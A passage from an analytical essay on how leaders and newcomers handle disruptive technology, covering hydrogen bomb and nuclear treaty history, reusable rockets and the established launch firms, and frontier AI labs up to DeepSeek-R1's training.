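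Another reply concerns the radioactive dust from Mike. Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the dust may well have given Soviet scientists the essential secret, that the fusion fuel had to be strongly compressed. They found that Britain had learned the same thing from the dust of the 1955 Soviet test. If they are right about Mike, testing first helped the Soviet Union build its own hydrogen bomb. But several Soviet weapon scientists later said that they had got nothing useful from Mike's dust and had worked out the design themselves. If so, York's worst plausible date is more likely than he thought.

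York also assumed that American scientists would have made their key discovery roughly on schedule. For a year after Truman's decision, they had no design that worked. In a 1954 account that York later printed as an appendix to his book, the physicist Hans Bethe described how the original idea for the Super failed before Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a better one in early 1951. York thought Teller's progress had depended on a test in the spring of 1951 that was part of the response to the first Soviet bomb. Nobody could have promised in 1953 that a similar insight would come by 1956.

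Even if the United States had delayed its hydrogen bomb by a few years, the result would probably not have been a military disaster. By 1955 it had well over 2,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union had about 200. The political damage is harder to judge. In 1957 Sputnik, a small Soviet satellite, badly shook American confidence, and a Soviet monopoly on hydrogen bombs might have shaken it much more. York argues persuasively that the United States could have waited, but he understates the risk.

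Galison and Bernstein (1989) trace how scientists' positions on the hydrogen bomb shifted. Fermi, who had called the weapon evil, went to Los Alamos in 1950 to help with the calculations. In 1952 Oppenheimer and Bush urged Acheson to delay the Mike test. York later wrote, in a book preface quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Advisors* (2011), that the United States had made the whole arms race run faster than American security required, partly because it was richer and its science produced more ideas.

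### The test ban of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Fallout made nuclear testing a public issue. In 1954 the American Bravo test spread radioactive ash over a Japanese fishing boat and several inhabited islands, and protests grew over the following years. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the air, under water and in space. They had also wanted to ban underground tests but could not agree on inspections. The United States had lowered its demand to seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, while the Soviet Union had offered no more than three.

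The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, namely the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. In return they received access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

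The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a nearly pure example of a freezing agreement, because it wrote the existing ranking of nuclear powers into law. India objected to this and never joined, and neither did Israel or Pakistan. Nearly every other country joined. Many of them did not want to build the bomb and mainly wanted to keep their neighbours from building it.

### The United States as "the equalizee"

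The end of the Cold War changed what the United States stood to gain from such limits. By 1992 the Soviet Union had collapsed and no country could match American conventional forces. Aspin told the MIT graduates that nuclear weapons were still "the big equalizer", but that the United States was now "not the equalizer but the equalizee". He said Washington should wave the magic wand at once if someone offered it again.

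Aspin's example was the war against Iraq the year before. He wasn't sure that it would have ended the same way if Saddam Hussein had had half a dozen usable nuclear weapons and could have hit Tel Aviv, Riyadh or Ankara. A few bombs might have cancelled much of the advantage of the best-equipped army in the world, even though Iraq could never have built a comparable army.

Aspin concluded that the United States should stop testing because it no longer needed new warheads to offset Soviet tanks, and because its tests made it harder to persuade other countries not to build bombs. He also wanted limited defences against missiles, and thought that force might sometimes be the only way to stop a new nuclear power. *U.S. Begins "Counter-Proliferation" Against Mass Weapons* (Carey, 1993) reported that by December 1993, when Aspin was defence secretary, he was calling for a more aggressive policy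 of "counter-proliferation". Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, in *A subtle call to greatness*, find the same change more broadly. The end of the Cold War strengthened the American push against proliferation, because countries that resisted could no longer play one superpower off against the other.

A country can prefer a world without nuclear weapons and still refuse to be the first to give them up. The United States refused in 1946, and it later kept thousands of warheads.

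The United States held its last nuclear test in September 1992, and four years later the UN General Assembly adopted a treaty banning all nuclear explosions. The table gives the usual test counts, though lists differ by a few, mostly over how to count explosions set off together. Britain conducted its 24 underground tests in Nevada with American help.

| Country | First test | Last test | Air, water and space | Underground | Total |
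|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1992 | 215 | 815 | 1,030 |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 1990 | 219 | 496 | 715 |
| France | 1960 | 1996 | 50 | 160 | 210 |
| Britain | 1952 | 1991 | 21 | 24 | 45 |
| China | 1964 | 1996 | 23 | 22 | 45 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 2017 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| India | 1974 | 1998 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 1998 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

### Which lead did the treaties protect?

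The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did little to slow the countries that already had nuclear weapons. The United States carried out about two-thirds of its nuclear tests after the treaty. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told sceptical senators that the treaty would prolong American superiority by pushing the Soviet Union into underground testing, where Americans had more experience. He was trying to win their support, so he had reason to stress this advantage. If he believed it, he was largely wrong. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles, and by the end of the 1970s it had more warheads than the United States.

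The historian John Maurer argues in *Competitive Arms Control* (2022) that the Nixon administration pursued missile talks with the Soviet Union partly to gain an advantage. The 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers and let the Soviet Union have more of them. But it left out bombers, where the United States was ahead, and did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. The United States had begun fitting missiles with several warheads in 1970, and the Soviet Union did not do so until the middle of the decade. In Maurer's account, the limits shifted the competition from missile numbers, where the Soviet Union was building faster, to technology, where Americans expected to win.

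The 1972 terms fit this reading well, but the American advantage did not last. Soviet missiles were larger, so once Soviet designers mastered multiple warheads, they could fit more of them on each missile than the Americans could. An agreement that moves the competition into the leader's best field helps the leader only while it stays ahead there.

The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests seems to favour the United States, which has data from 1,030 tests, 23 times as many as China, and very powerful computers to make use of them. India refused to sign, partly because the treaty would let the existing nuclear powers go on improving their weapons without explosions. Yet the US Senate voted against ratifying it in 1999. Opponents feared that other countries would cheat with small tests, and that the United States might one day need to test its own ageing warheads.

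The treaties did much more to protect the two superpowers' joint lead over other countries. Coe and Vaynman (2015) explain the Non-Proliferation Treaty as collusion between the United States and the Soviet Union to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Their game-theory model combines two older explanations, that the treaty is a bargain most countries accept freely and that it is a cartel the nuclear powers impose. They argue that the treaty needs both. Some states want the bomb whatever others do, so the superpowers have to coerce them, but they can sustain this only if most states comply without coercion.

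Each superpower also needed the other to take part, since otherwise one would take on the burden of restraining its allies while the other let its own allies arm. Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers were willing to cooperate by the 1960s because they had seen what happened when allies got the bomb. France tested one in 1960 and left NATO's military command six years later. China tested one in 1964, when its alliance with Moscow was already falling apart. Coe and Vaynman checked the theory against data on how the superpowers reacted to states that refused to join the treaty or broke its rules. They conclude that the treaty substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had not found.

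In August 1977 Soviet officials told Washington that a satellite had spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert. American intelligence confirmed it, and both superpowers and several Western governments pressed South Africa, which abandoned the site. But the United States sometimes put other goals ahead of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, it needed Pakistan's help, and the American defence secretary, Harold Brown, said that it still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would set the matter aside for the time being.

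In a forum introduced by Maddux (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, the historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes their explanation for the timing. He doubts that trouble with France and China was the main cause, and thinks the Soviet Union worried mostly about West Germany getting the bomb. American policy changed when Soviet missiles could reach the United States and the Berlin and Cuban crises had shown both governments how easily a war might start. While the United States was safe from attack, sharing some control of nuclear weapons with its allies helped hold NATO together. Once it was vulnerable, every additional country with some control over nuclear weapons made a disaster more likely.

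Other evidence also points to shared fear. The superpowers set up a direct link between their capitals and signed the test ban within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. In March 1963 Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers. The Soviet Union signed the test ban even though McNamara was recommending it as a way to keep the Soviets behind. They probably wouldn't have done so unless they valued something other than their rank, such as less fallout or a lower risk of war.

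Two states that fear the same danger can still each try to shape an agreement in their own favour, as Nixon did in Maurer's account. Fear may explain why they reached agreements at all, while competition explains more about the terms. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy expected.

### The treaties in late 2026

The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026 (Democracy Now!, *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty*, 2026). It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, and its expiration left the two largest arsenals without an agreed cap for the first time in decades.

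The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, but its members agree on little. Their review conference in May 2026 ended in deadlock over Iran, after disputes about a single region had also blocked the conferences of 2015 and 2022 (Goodman 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*). Six months later, members were still divided over disarmament, the spread of weapons and civilian nuclear energy (Khotcholava 2026, *The fault lines that persist six months on*). North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, is the only country to have left.

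Countries tired of waiting for disarmament created a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and it took effect in 2021. *Democracy Now!* reports that 101 countries have joined or are in the process of joining. They include none of the nine nuclear powers and none of the allies that rely on American nuclear protection.

President Clinton signed the 1996 test ban treaty with the pen Kennedy had used in 1963, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force, because 44 named countries must ratify it first and several, including the United States and China, have not. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) reports that all the signatories are nonetheless complying.

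Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that the United States and Russia both threatened to resume nuclear testing in late 2025, and that President Trump accused Russia and China of testing already, which they deny. The United States would have more to lose than its rivals if everyone resumed testing, because it already has the most test data. China has conducted only 45 tests, so it would probably learn more from each new one.

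## Reusable rockets and the established launch companies

Until December 2015, every company that put satellites into orbit threw its rocket away on each flight. The leaders in this case are two of those companies. The European firm Arianespace led the commercial market with its Ariane 5 rocket, and United Launch Alliance (ULA), which Boeing and Lockheed Martin formed in 2006, launched nearly all of the large American military satellites. The follower is SpaceX, which Elon Musk founded in 2002. Both leaders depended on factories that built a new rocket for every flight, so a reusable rocket could leave those factories with little work.

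### What reuse saves

A typical large rocket has two stages. The first stage, or booster, burns for a few minutes and drops away well below orbital speed, and the second stage carries the satellite the rest of the way. The booster is easier to bring back because it is moving more slowly, and it carries the most expensive engines. SpaceX's boosters save some fuel, fire their engines to slow down, and land upright on a ship or near the launch pad.

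A simple example shows how much reuse might save. Suppose a launch costs $60 million, half for the booster and half for everything else, including the second stage, fuel and launch crew. The rocket can lift 20 tonnes if the booster is thrown away, but only 14 if the booster keeps enough fuel to land. Recovering the booster and preparing it to fly again costs $4 million per flight. These numbers are all assumptions, although *Launch Vehicle Recovery and Reuse* (Ragab, Cheatwood and colleagues, 2015) used the same 30 per cent loss of payload for a landing at sea. If each booster flies n times, a launch costs 30 + 30/n + 4 million dollars.

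| Flights per booster | Cost per launch ($ million) | Cost per tonne with a full load ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, thrown away | 60 | 3.00 |
| 1, landed but never reused | 64 | 4.57 |
| 2 | 49 | 3.50 |
| 4 | 41.5 | 2.96 |
| 10 | 37 | 2.64 |
| 20 | 35.5 | 2.54 |

With a full load, the booster has to fly four times before reuse pays. If the satellite weighs only ten tonnes, the capacity lost to reuse doesn't matter, and reuse pays from the second flight. Most of the saving comes early, and the cost per launch never falls below $34 million because the company still throws away the second stage.

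ULA's engineers thought the payload capacity lost to reuse was the most important factor in whether reuse saved money. Reed, Holguin and colleagues calculated in *Vulcan Reuse* that a rocket that gives up 30 per cent of its payload must halve its hardware cost to match the price per kilogram of a throwaway rocket. The total cost has to fall by 30 per cent, and reuse does not reduce the cost of launch operations, which can make up more than a third of the total. But they recognised that some payloads fill the available space before they reach the weight limit. SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites, which it launched 60 at a time in that period, left the rocket enough spare performance to bring the booster home.

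### Why the saving depends on flying often

The table assumes that a booster always costs $30 million to build, which is true only if the factory stays busy. If the factory costs $200 million a year to run, however many boosters it builds, and each booster needs another $10 million of parts and labour, then each one costs $30 million when the factory builds ten a year.

Now suppose the company still launches ten times a year but uses each booster ten times. It needs one new booster a year, which costs $210 million because that figure includes the whole cost of the factory. Recovery and refurbishment add $40 million, bringing the annual cost to $250 million, compared with $300 million for ten throwaway boosters. The company saves $5 million a launch, not the $23 million shown in the table. If reuse cost $1 billion to develop, the company would need 20 years to earn it back.

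A company that launches 100 times a year would save at least $500 million a year and recover the same investment in two years. This estimate favors throwaway rockets, because it assumes the same factory could build 100 boosters a year without expanding.

Ragab and colleagues include this effect in their formula as a factor F, the rise in the cost of each booster when the factory makes fewer of them. In the example with ten launches a year, F is 7. A rocket that can survive repeated flights also costs more to design and build. Satellite Today (2018) reported that Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, needed its New Glenn rocket to fly at least 25 times to meet its targets.

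In 2018 few launch companies could hope to fly that often. The head of launchers at CNES, the French space agency, estimated that only around 25 satellites a year were open to worldwide competition, according to Satellite Observation's *CNES director of launchers talks reusable rockets* (2018). An established company that assumed this market would stay the same size had good reason to doubt that reuse would pay.

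### The Space Shuttle's record

The established companies had also seen the Space Shuttle, the best-known reusable spacecraft, fail to save money. The CNES official recalled that it was supposed to launch once a week at $30 million a flight. It ended up flying about six times a year at about $1 billion a flight. Ragab and colleagues divided the programme's total cost of $209 billion among all its missions and put the average at more than $1.5 billion. Adding one more flight cost about $450 million in 2011. Technicians had to inspect the heat shield tiles one by one and remove the main engines for an overhaul.

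NASA paid for much of a $1.33 billion programme to build the X-33, a small test version of a fully reusable successor to the Space Shuttle. It cancelled the X-33 after a fuel tank failed in testing, and the craft never flew.

Europe had profited from the Shuttle's failure. The CNES official said that Europeans "built Ariane on the lost bet of the Shuttle", since a cheaper Shuttle would have taken many of Ariane's customers. But the Shuttle was a poor guide to what boosters could do. It brought a large crewed spacecraft back from orbital speed, whereas a returning booster has much less energy to shed and no crew to protect.

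The National Academies' *Reusable Booster System* (2012), a review of an Air Force plan for reusable boosters, reported that hardware thrown away on each flight made up about 70 per cent of the recurring cost of existing rockets. It suggested that a booster flown 50 to 100 times might save half the cost or more. The established launch companies could read this report, so ignorance is not a good explanation for their caution about reusable rockets.

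### Ariane 6 and the factory that would build one rocket a year

In December 2014 European governments agreed to develop Ariane 6, a cheaper successor to Ariane 5 that would still fly only once. SpaceX first landed a booster from its main rocket, Falcon 9, a year later. Europe was also badly placed to copy it. According to *Reusable space launchers*, an Assemblée nationale briefing for the French parliament, Europe had no powerful reusable engine with adjustable thrust and had not mastered bringing a stage back, while Americans had been working on stage recovery for a decade. Europe's rocket factories were very good at making Ariane, but much of what they knew did not carry over to boosters that land.

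The best-known explanation for the European choice came later, in 2018, from Alain Charmeau, who ran ArianeGroup, the company that builds Ariane. He told the German magazine *Der Spiegel* that reuse would need about 30 launches a year to justify its cost. If Europe had ten guaranteed launches a year and a rocket it could use ten times, he said, it would build one rocket a year. "I cannot tell my teams: 'Goodbye, see you next year!'" he added, according to GlobalSpec's *Ariane Group Chief on SpaceX and Reusable Boosters*.

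People often quote Charmeau's remark as a confession that Europe rejected a better rocket to protect jobs. Jobs certainly mattered, and *Where is the European satellite-launching industry headed* (Charmeau, 2019) lists preserving them among the industry's aims, along with keeping its know-how. The European Space Agency (ESA) also awards contracts roughly in proportion to what each member state pays in, so a smaller factory would have meant less work for every country that funded the rocket.

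But Charmeau's arithmetic was reasonable. He assumed ten launches a year and ten uses per rocket, as in the factory example above, where reuse saves only $5 million a launch. A team that builds one rocket a year may also forget how to do it well, as the makers of Fogbank did. His weak assumption was that Europe would launch only about ten times a year, whatever a launch cost. He was also defending a decision ministers had made four years earlier, so the interview is better evidence of why the company was content with it than of why governments made it.

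Charmeau also complained that the American government subsidised SpaceX by paying it well for launches. That was partly fair, since government contracts did help SpaceX, but Ariane 6 was still expensive. *Ariane chief seems frustrated with SpaceX for driving down launch costs*, a press report on the interview, estimated that it would cost at least 25 per cent more than SpaceX was charging at the time, before any discount for used boosters.

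Ariane 6 first flew in July 2024, four years late and a year after the last Ariane 5. During the delay, Europe launched its Euclid space telescope and several of its Galileo navigation satellites on Falcon 9. ESA's members agreed to support Ariane 6 with up to €340 million a year, mainly so that they could launch their own satellites without needing anyone else's permission, which Ariane 6 does allow.

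### ULA's guaranteed orders

ULA had even less need to take risks. For years it was the only company the US Air Force had certified to launch its most important satellites. Besides buying the rockets, the Air Force paid ULA roughly $1 billion a year to keep its launch teams and facilities ready. In December 2013 the Air Force also committed to buying 36 rocket cores from ULA over several years without competition. (A core is a first stage, and the largest rockets use three.) Buying in bulk kept the factory busy, lowered the price of each core, and gave ULA a reason to keep making many of them.

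SpaceX sued the Air Force in April 2014, asking for the right to compete for national security launches. The Air Force could reply that SpaceX had not yet finished certification. They settled in January 2015, when the Air Force agreed to open more launches to competition. The Air Force certified Falcon 9 that May. The following year SpaceX won its first contract under the new arrangement, an $82.7 million navigation satellite launch that ULA did not bid on.

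ULA did plan to reuse part of its new Vulcan rocket. The booster's two engines would detach and return to Earth with an inflatable heat shield and a parachute, and ULA would discard the rest of the booster. The plan reduced payload only slightly, and Ragab and colleagues expected it to break even after a couple of uses. By the same calculation, a booster that flew back to its launch site would never break even. They warned that the results depended on estimates, some based on what SpaceX had published.

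Tory Bruno, then ULA's chief executive, told FlightGlobal that a whole booster would have to fly about ten times to break even, and that even free reuse would cut the price by only 25 to 30 per cent. On those figures, a fully loaded rocket that gave up 30 per cent of its payload for reuse could never break even, however often it flew. But Bruno was describing a company with high costs outside the booster, and reuse was worth more to a rival that spent less on everything else. ULA's Vulcan first flew in January 2024 and did not recover its engines.

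SpaceX had no throwaway-rocket business of that size to protect, so the replacement effect gave it little reason to hold back. It could also practice landings cheaply, because its customers had already paid for the boosters, which had done their job once the second stage separated. A crash cost SpaceX little more than the landing equipment and some damage to its ship.

### How NASA paid for ULA's competitor

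SpaceX could not have done this without the American government. In 2006, with the Shuttle due to retire, NASA offered companies money to develop rockets and spacecraft that could carry cargo to the International Space Station. It paid fixed sums when companies reached agreed milestones, and required them to invest their own money as well. SpaceX eventually received $396 million. In December 2008, when SpaceX was close to running out of cash, NASA also gave it a $1.6 billion contract for 12 cargo flights.

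Falcon 9 first flew in June 2010. SpaceX reported spending about $300 million to develop it, while NASA estimated, using its cost model, that the agency's traditional approach would have cost about $4 billion.

NASA wanted a cargo service and did not ask for a reusable rocket. There is little sign that anyone in the government planned to replace ULA, and the Air Force was signing its bulk order with ULA while NASA was paying SpaceX to fly cargo. Because the two agencies had different needs and separate budgets, the country could back a newcomer without first overcoming its established supplier's resistance. Europe's governments had put most of their launch money into one family of rockets and had no company comparable to SpaceX outside it.

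SpaceX landed a Falcon 9 booster for the first time on 21 December 2015 and reflew one on 30 March 2017. By late 2018 it was reusing boosters on more than half of its launches, according to the French parliamentary briefing.

### Who launches now

SpaceX's launches then grew from 61 in 2022 to 98 in 2023, 134 in 2024 and 165 in 2025, according to Universe Magazine's *Confirmation of space trends*. The table covers all of 2025. Most of its figures come from the astronomer Jonathan McDowell's data, as reported in Payload's *2025 Orbital Launch Attempts by Country*, and those for China and Russia come from BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review*.

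| Country or company | Orbital launch attempts in 2025 |
|---|---|
| World | 329 |
| United States | 181 |
| SpaceX | 170 |
| United Launch Alliance | 6 |
| China | 93 |
| Russia | 17 |
| Arianespace (Ariane 6) | 4 |

Launch counts vary a little. SpaceX's 170 includes five Starship tests that deliberately stopped just short of orbit. *SpaceX, China drive new record for orbital launches in 2025* (Foust, 2026) excludes these and counts 324 launches worldwide. BryceTech counts 193 American launches because it includes Rocket Lab, an American company that launches mostly from New Zealand. The American share has hardly changed since, with 121 of 226 attempts so far in 2026, according to *Satellite statistics* on Jonathan's Space Pages.

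American companies made no commercial launches to orbit in 2011. By 2025 the United States was launching about twice as often as China, although United Launch Alliance (ULA), which had dominated American military launches, flew only six times. ULA lost business largely to SpaceX, another American company, so the country as a whole gave up very little. Arianespace also lost customers mostly to SpaceX, but no European company made up for the loss.

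SpaceX took less of the old market than its launch counts suggest, because most of its flights carry its own Starlink satellites. Spaceflight Now (2026) reported the 80th Starlink mission of the year on 5 September. SpaceX became its own largest customer, which gave its boosters enough flights to pay for reuse and solved the problem that had put off Charmeau.

Starlink also helped keep the older companies in business. Amazon, which is building a competing satellite network, ordered 38 launches from ULA and 18 from Arianespace in April 2022, before either company's new rocket had flown.

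The United States' success with reusable rockets has made it very dependent on one supplier, SpaceX. In June 2025, during a quarrel with President Trump, Elon Musk announced that SpaceX would retire the Dragon spacecraft, which NASA relied on to carry astronauts, but he took this back within hours. The government had replaced one dominant launch company with another, which also owned the world's largest satellite network.

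### SpaceX builds a replacement for Falcon 9

SpaceX is now the leader, and it is trying to make its own Falcon 9 obsolete with Starship, a much larger rocket whose two stages are both meant to land and fly again. Falcon 9 loses its second stage on every flight, which sets a minimum cost per launch, like the $34 million in the example. Reusing both stages would remove most of that cost, though heat and speed make the upper stage much harder to recover.

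Starship reached orbit for the first time on 28 September 2026 and released 26 new Starlink satellites. On its next flight, in November, the upper stage spent almost a day in space and returned to Texas, where the launch tower caught it in its mechanical arms for the first time, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test* (2026). SpaceX had hoped to catch the booster on the same flight but brought it down in the Gulf of Mexico instead. *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test* (Dinner, 2026) reports that SpaceX has caught three boosters of an earlier version and reused two, but has not yet recovered one of the current version. Repairs between flights used up the savings expected from reusing the Shuttle, and nobody knows what repairs a returning Starship upper stage will need or what they will cost, because SpaceX has not yet flown one twice.

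Falcon 9 was still the world's dominant rocket when SpaceX began to spend heavily on Starship. A simple reading of the replacement effect would predict more reluctance. Starlink probably explains much of the difference. When SpaceX launches its own satellites, a cheaper rocket lowers its costs without reducing its income. Starship also lets the company launch better satellites. Dinner reports that one Starship load adds as much network capacity as ten Falcon 9 launches of the previous satellite model. A company that only sold launches to others would have to worry that ten times the capacity per flight meant far fewer flights to sell.

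Competition gives SpaceX another reason to hurry. Blue Origin landed a New Glenn booster in November 2025, and several Chinese companies are close behind. Musk, who controls SpaceX, also wants a rocket that can carry people to Mars, which Falcon 9 cannot do. These motives are hard to separate from the outside, but they all favor replacing Falcon 9 quickly, and similar pressures push AI companies to replace their own models.

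SpaceX still uses its older rocket, Falcon 9, for most of its work while it tests Starship. It launched its 700th Falcon on 13 September 2026. Starburst's *Global orbital launches hit record high in 2025* predicts that Falcon 9 launches will peak as missions move to Starship. The overlap between the two rockets lowers the risk of going first, because Falcon 9 can keep earning money if Starship runs late.

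### Chinese and European reusable rockets

China recovered its first booster on 10 July 2026, about ten and a half years after SpaceX. The Long March 10B, a state-built rocket on its maiden flight, came down into a net at sea. Bela's *China recovers reusable rocket used in the maiden launch* (2026) reported the recovery, citing state media. On 19 August the private company LandSpace landed the booster of its Zhuque-3 rocket on legs in Gansu province, according to Xinhua's *China launches Zhuque-3, achieving its first rocket recovery on land* (2026). An attempt the previous December had ended in a crash.

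Neither booster had flown again by late November. *All 9 recovered engines from China's Zhuque-3 reusable rocket pass acceptance tests* (Chu, 2026) reports that LandSpace took the engines apart, replaced some fasteners, and test-fired them successfully. The company says the first stage makes up about 70 per cent of the rocket's build cost, and it aims for a launch price below 20,000 yuan (about $3,000) per kilogram. SpaceX took 15 months from its first landing to its first reflight, so LandSpace could be quicker.

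*China recovered its first reusable rocket* (2026) lists five other Chinese rockets that could soon become reusable, and plans for the Long March 9, which would be about the size of Starship. China also has the demand that Europe lacked, because it is building its own large satellite networks. But if Starship works, China's new rockets will arrive just as SpaceX moves to the next generation.

Europe is further behind. ESA expected its test vehicle Themis to make a first short hop in early 2026, but in October Géraldine Naja, who directs ESA's space transport work, was not sure it would fly that year, because winter was approaching at the launch site in northern Sweden (Parsonson 2026, *ESA Director "Not Sure" Themis Will Make Its First Flight in 2026*). ArianeGroup test-fired Prometheus, the reusable engine that Europe had lacked in 2014, that month, but these tests were separate from the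 preparations for Themis (Parsonson 2026, *ESA Confirms Latest Prometheus Tests Not Connected to Themis Hop Preparations*). Germany's space agency has postponed ReFEx, which will test how a winged rocket stage could return, to May 2027 (Parsonson 2026, *Launch of DLR's Reusable Rocket Stage Demonstrator Slips to May 2027*).

Waiting to develop reusable rockets was much riskier for Europe than waiting to build ironclads had been for Britain, even if Charmeau was right about how much reuse would have saved on ten launches a year. Britain could let France launch the first ironclad because British shipyards could catch up within a few years. Twelve years after choosing Ariane 6, Europe still has not landed an orbital booster.

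## Frontier AI labs and new ways of building models

A better way of building AI models could end the lead of today's frontier labs, as landing boosters ended Arianespace's. Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable models, all by broadly the same method. Behind them are Chinese labs, which use that method with much less compute, and some newer companies that are trying other methods.

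### How a leading model is made

Nearly every leading model uses the transformer, a design that Vaswani and seven colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* while working at Google. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the transformer scores how relevant each earlier token is, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes in information from the earlier tokens in those proportions. It repeats this through many layers.

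Older designs read a passage one token at a time. A transformer can train on all of a passage's tokens at once, which suits graphics chips (GPUs) because they do many multiplications in parallel. The original model trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs. But the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the passage's length. A passage of 1,000 tokens needs about half a million comparisons in each layer, and one of 10,000 tokens needs about 50 million.

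Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token over a huge amount of text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how researchers measure its success. For example, they give the model "I really like" and look up the probability it gave to the actual next word, "chocolate". They take the negative natural logarithm of that probability and average the results over many tokens. A probability of 50 per cent contributes 0.69 and one of 10 per cent contributes 2.30, so a lower average, called the *loss*, means better prediction.

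Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts problems, often ones that a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, get their skill largely from this stage. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge and the later training lets it use that knowledge.

### What a new method would destroy

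Finished models are the most obvious part of a lab's stock, but they lose their value quickly anyway. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one capability score. Thirteen reasoning models set a new record on it between September 2024 and June 2026, about one every seven or eight weeks. A lab that makes its best model obsolete may lose a few months of sales, whereas a navy that made its battleships obsolete lost decades of service. The replacement effect should therefore be weak for models, as it is for a patent close to expiry.

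Labs would lose more if their tuned software and know-how stopped being useful. They have spent years learning how to split transformer training across tens of thousands of chips and what tends to go wrong. This knowledge is valuable enough to guard. The evaluation organisation METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers.

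Whether chips would keep their value depends on the type. GPUs can run almost any model design that consists mainly of large matrix multiplications, so most new methods would leave them useful. Etched, an American start-up, announced a chip in 2024 that runs only transformers, and a switch to another model design could make it worthless. Buildings and power supplies would stay useful either way, and labs would keep their money, users and most of their staff.

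A leader's compute could also lose some of its value without becoming obsolete. If a new method reached today's results with a hundredth of the compute, many more companies could afford to match today's models. The leaders could still run the method on a hundred times as many chips, but that would help only if extra compute kept improving the results.

### The American lead over China

Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026) that American frontier labs are six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts and that the United States has roughly seven times China's compute. Wang thinks the compute gap is widening, because American export controls limit which chips Chinese labs can buy and Beijing wants them to use Chinese ones. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance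 in May 2025 and China about 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one.

These are national totals, and no single lab controls its country's compute. Even so, the United States has a large lead in compute, which would keep its value under most new methods. China has other strengths. It has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with roughly 200 in the United States, and Segal reports that it trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers. Many of these researchers move to the United States, partly because, as Wang notes, they get more compute there.

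### Google and its own invention

Google adopted the transformer quickly where it improved an existing product. In 2019 it added BERT, a transformer that helps interpret queries, to its search engine. It was slower to release software that might answer questions without sending people to a page of links. By 2020 two Google engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had built a chatbot called Meena. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives refused to release it. The two engineers left in 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI.

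OpenAI, which had built its models on Google's design, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, 68 days later.

Google might have wanted to protect search because chatbots would have replaced a very profitable service with a less profitable one. Advertising brought in about four-fifths of its revenue, much of it from ads beside search results. In December 2022 The New York Times reported that chatbots were not well suited to showing ads. The following February, John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search.

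But the people involved gave other reasons. According to the Journal, executives objected that Meena did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, told staff in December 2022 that a company of Google's size risked its reputation in a way that a small start-up did not. Co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2025 that Google had invested too little and had been too scared to release chatbots because they say foolish things. The fear was realistic, since Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in February 2023 after an advertisement for Bard included a mistake about a space telescope.

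The direct evidence therefore points to Google's caution about its reputation, while the case that it was protecting its advertising rests mostly on its incentives. The two motives are hard to separate, because search was part of what made Google's reputation for reliable answers so valuable. OpenAI had no search engine whose users might lose trust in it.

Google remained strong despite waiting. It had its own AI chips, a large research staff and billions of users, and in March 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro became the first Google model to take the overall lead on Epoch AI's index, about 28 months after ChatGPT appeared. Google's search revenue rose from about $162 billion in 2022 to about $198 billion in 2024, although the company had begun putting AI-written answers above the links. Google is still one of the three American labs that Wang names as leading the field. But the delay helped create a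 strong competitor in ChatGPT, which had about 800 million weekly users by late 2025.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the cheap start of a new method

OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024 but hid most of their reasoning and did not publish how it had trained them. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, and published a description of the training. DeepSeek had first trained a version called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, V3, without showing it any worked solutions beforehand. A program rewarded R1-Zero for correct final answers and correct formatting. During training, its answers grew longer and it began to recheck its own steps.

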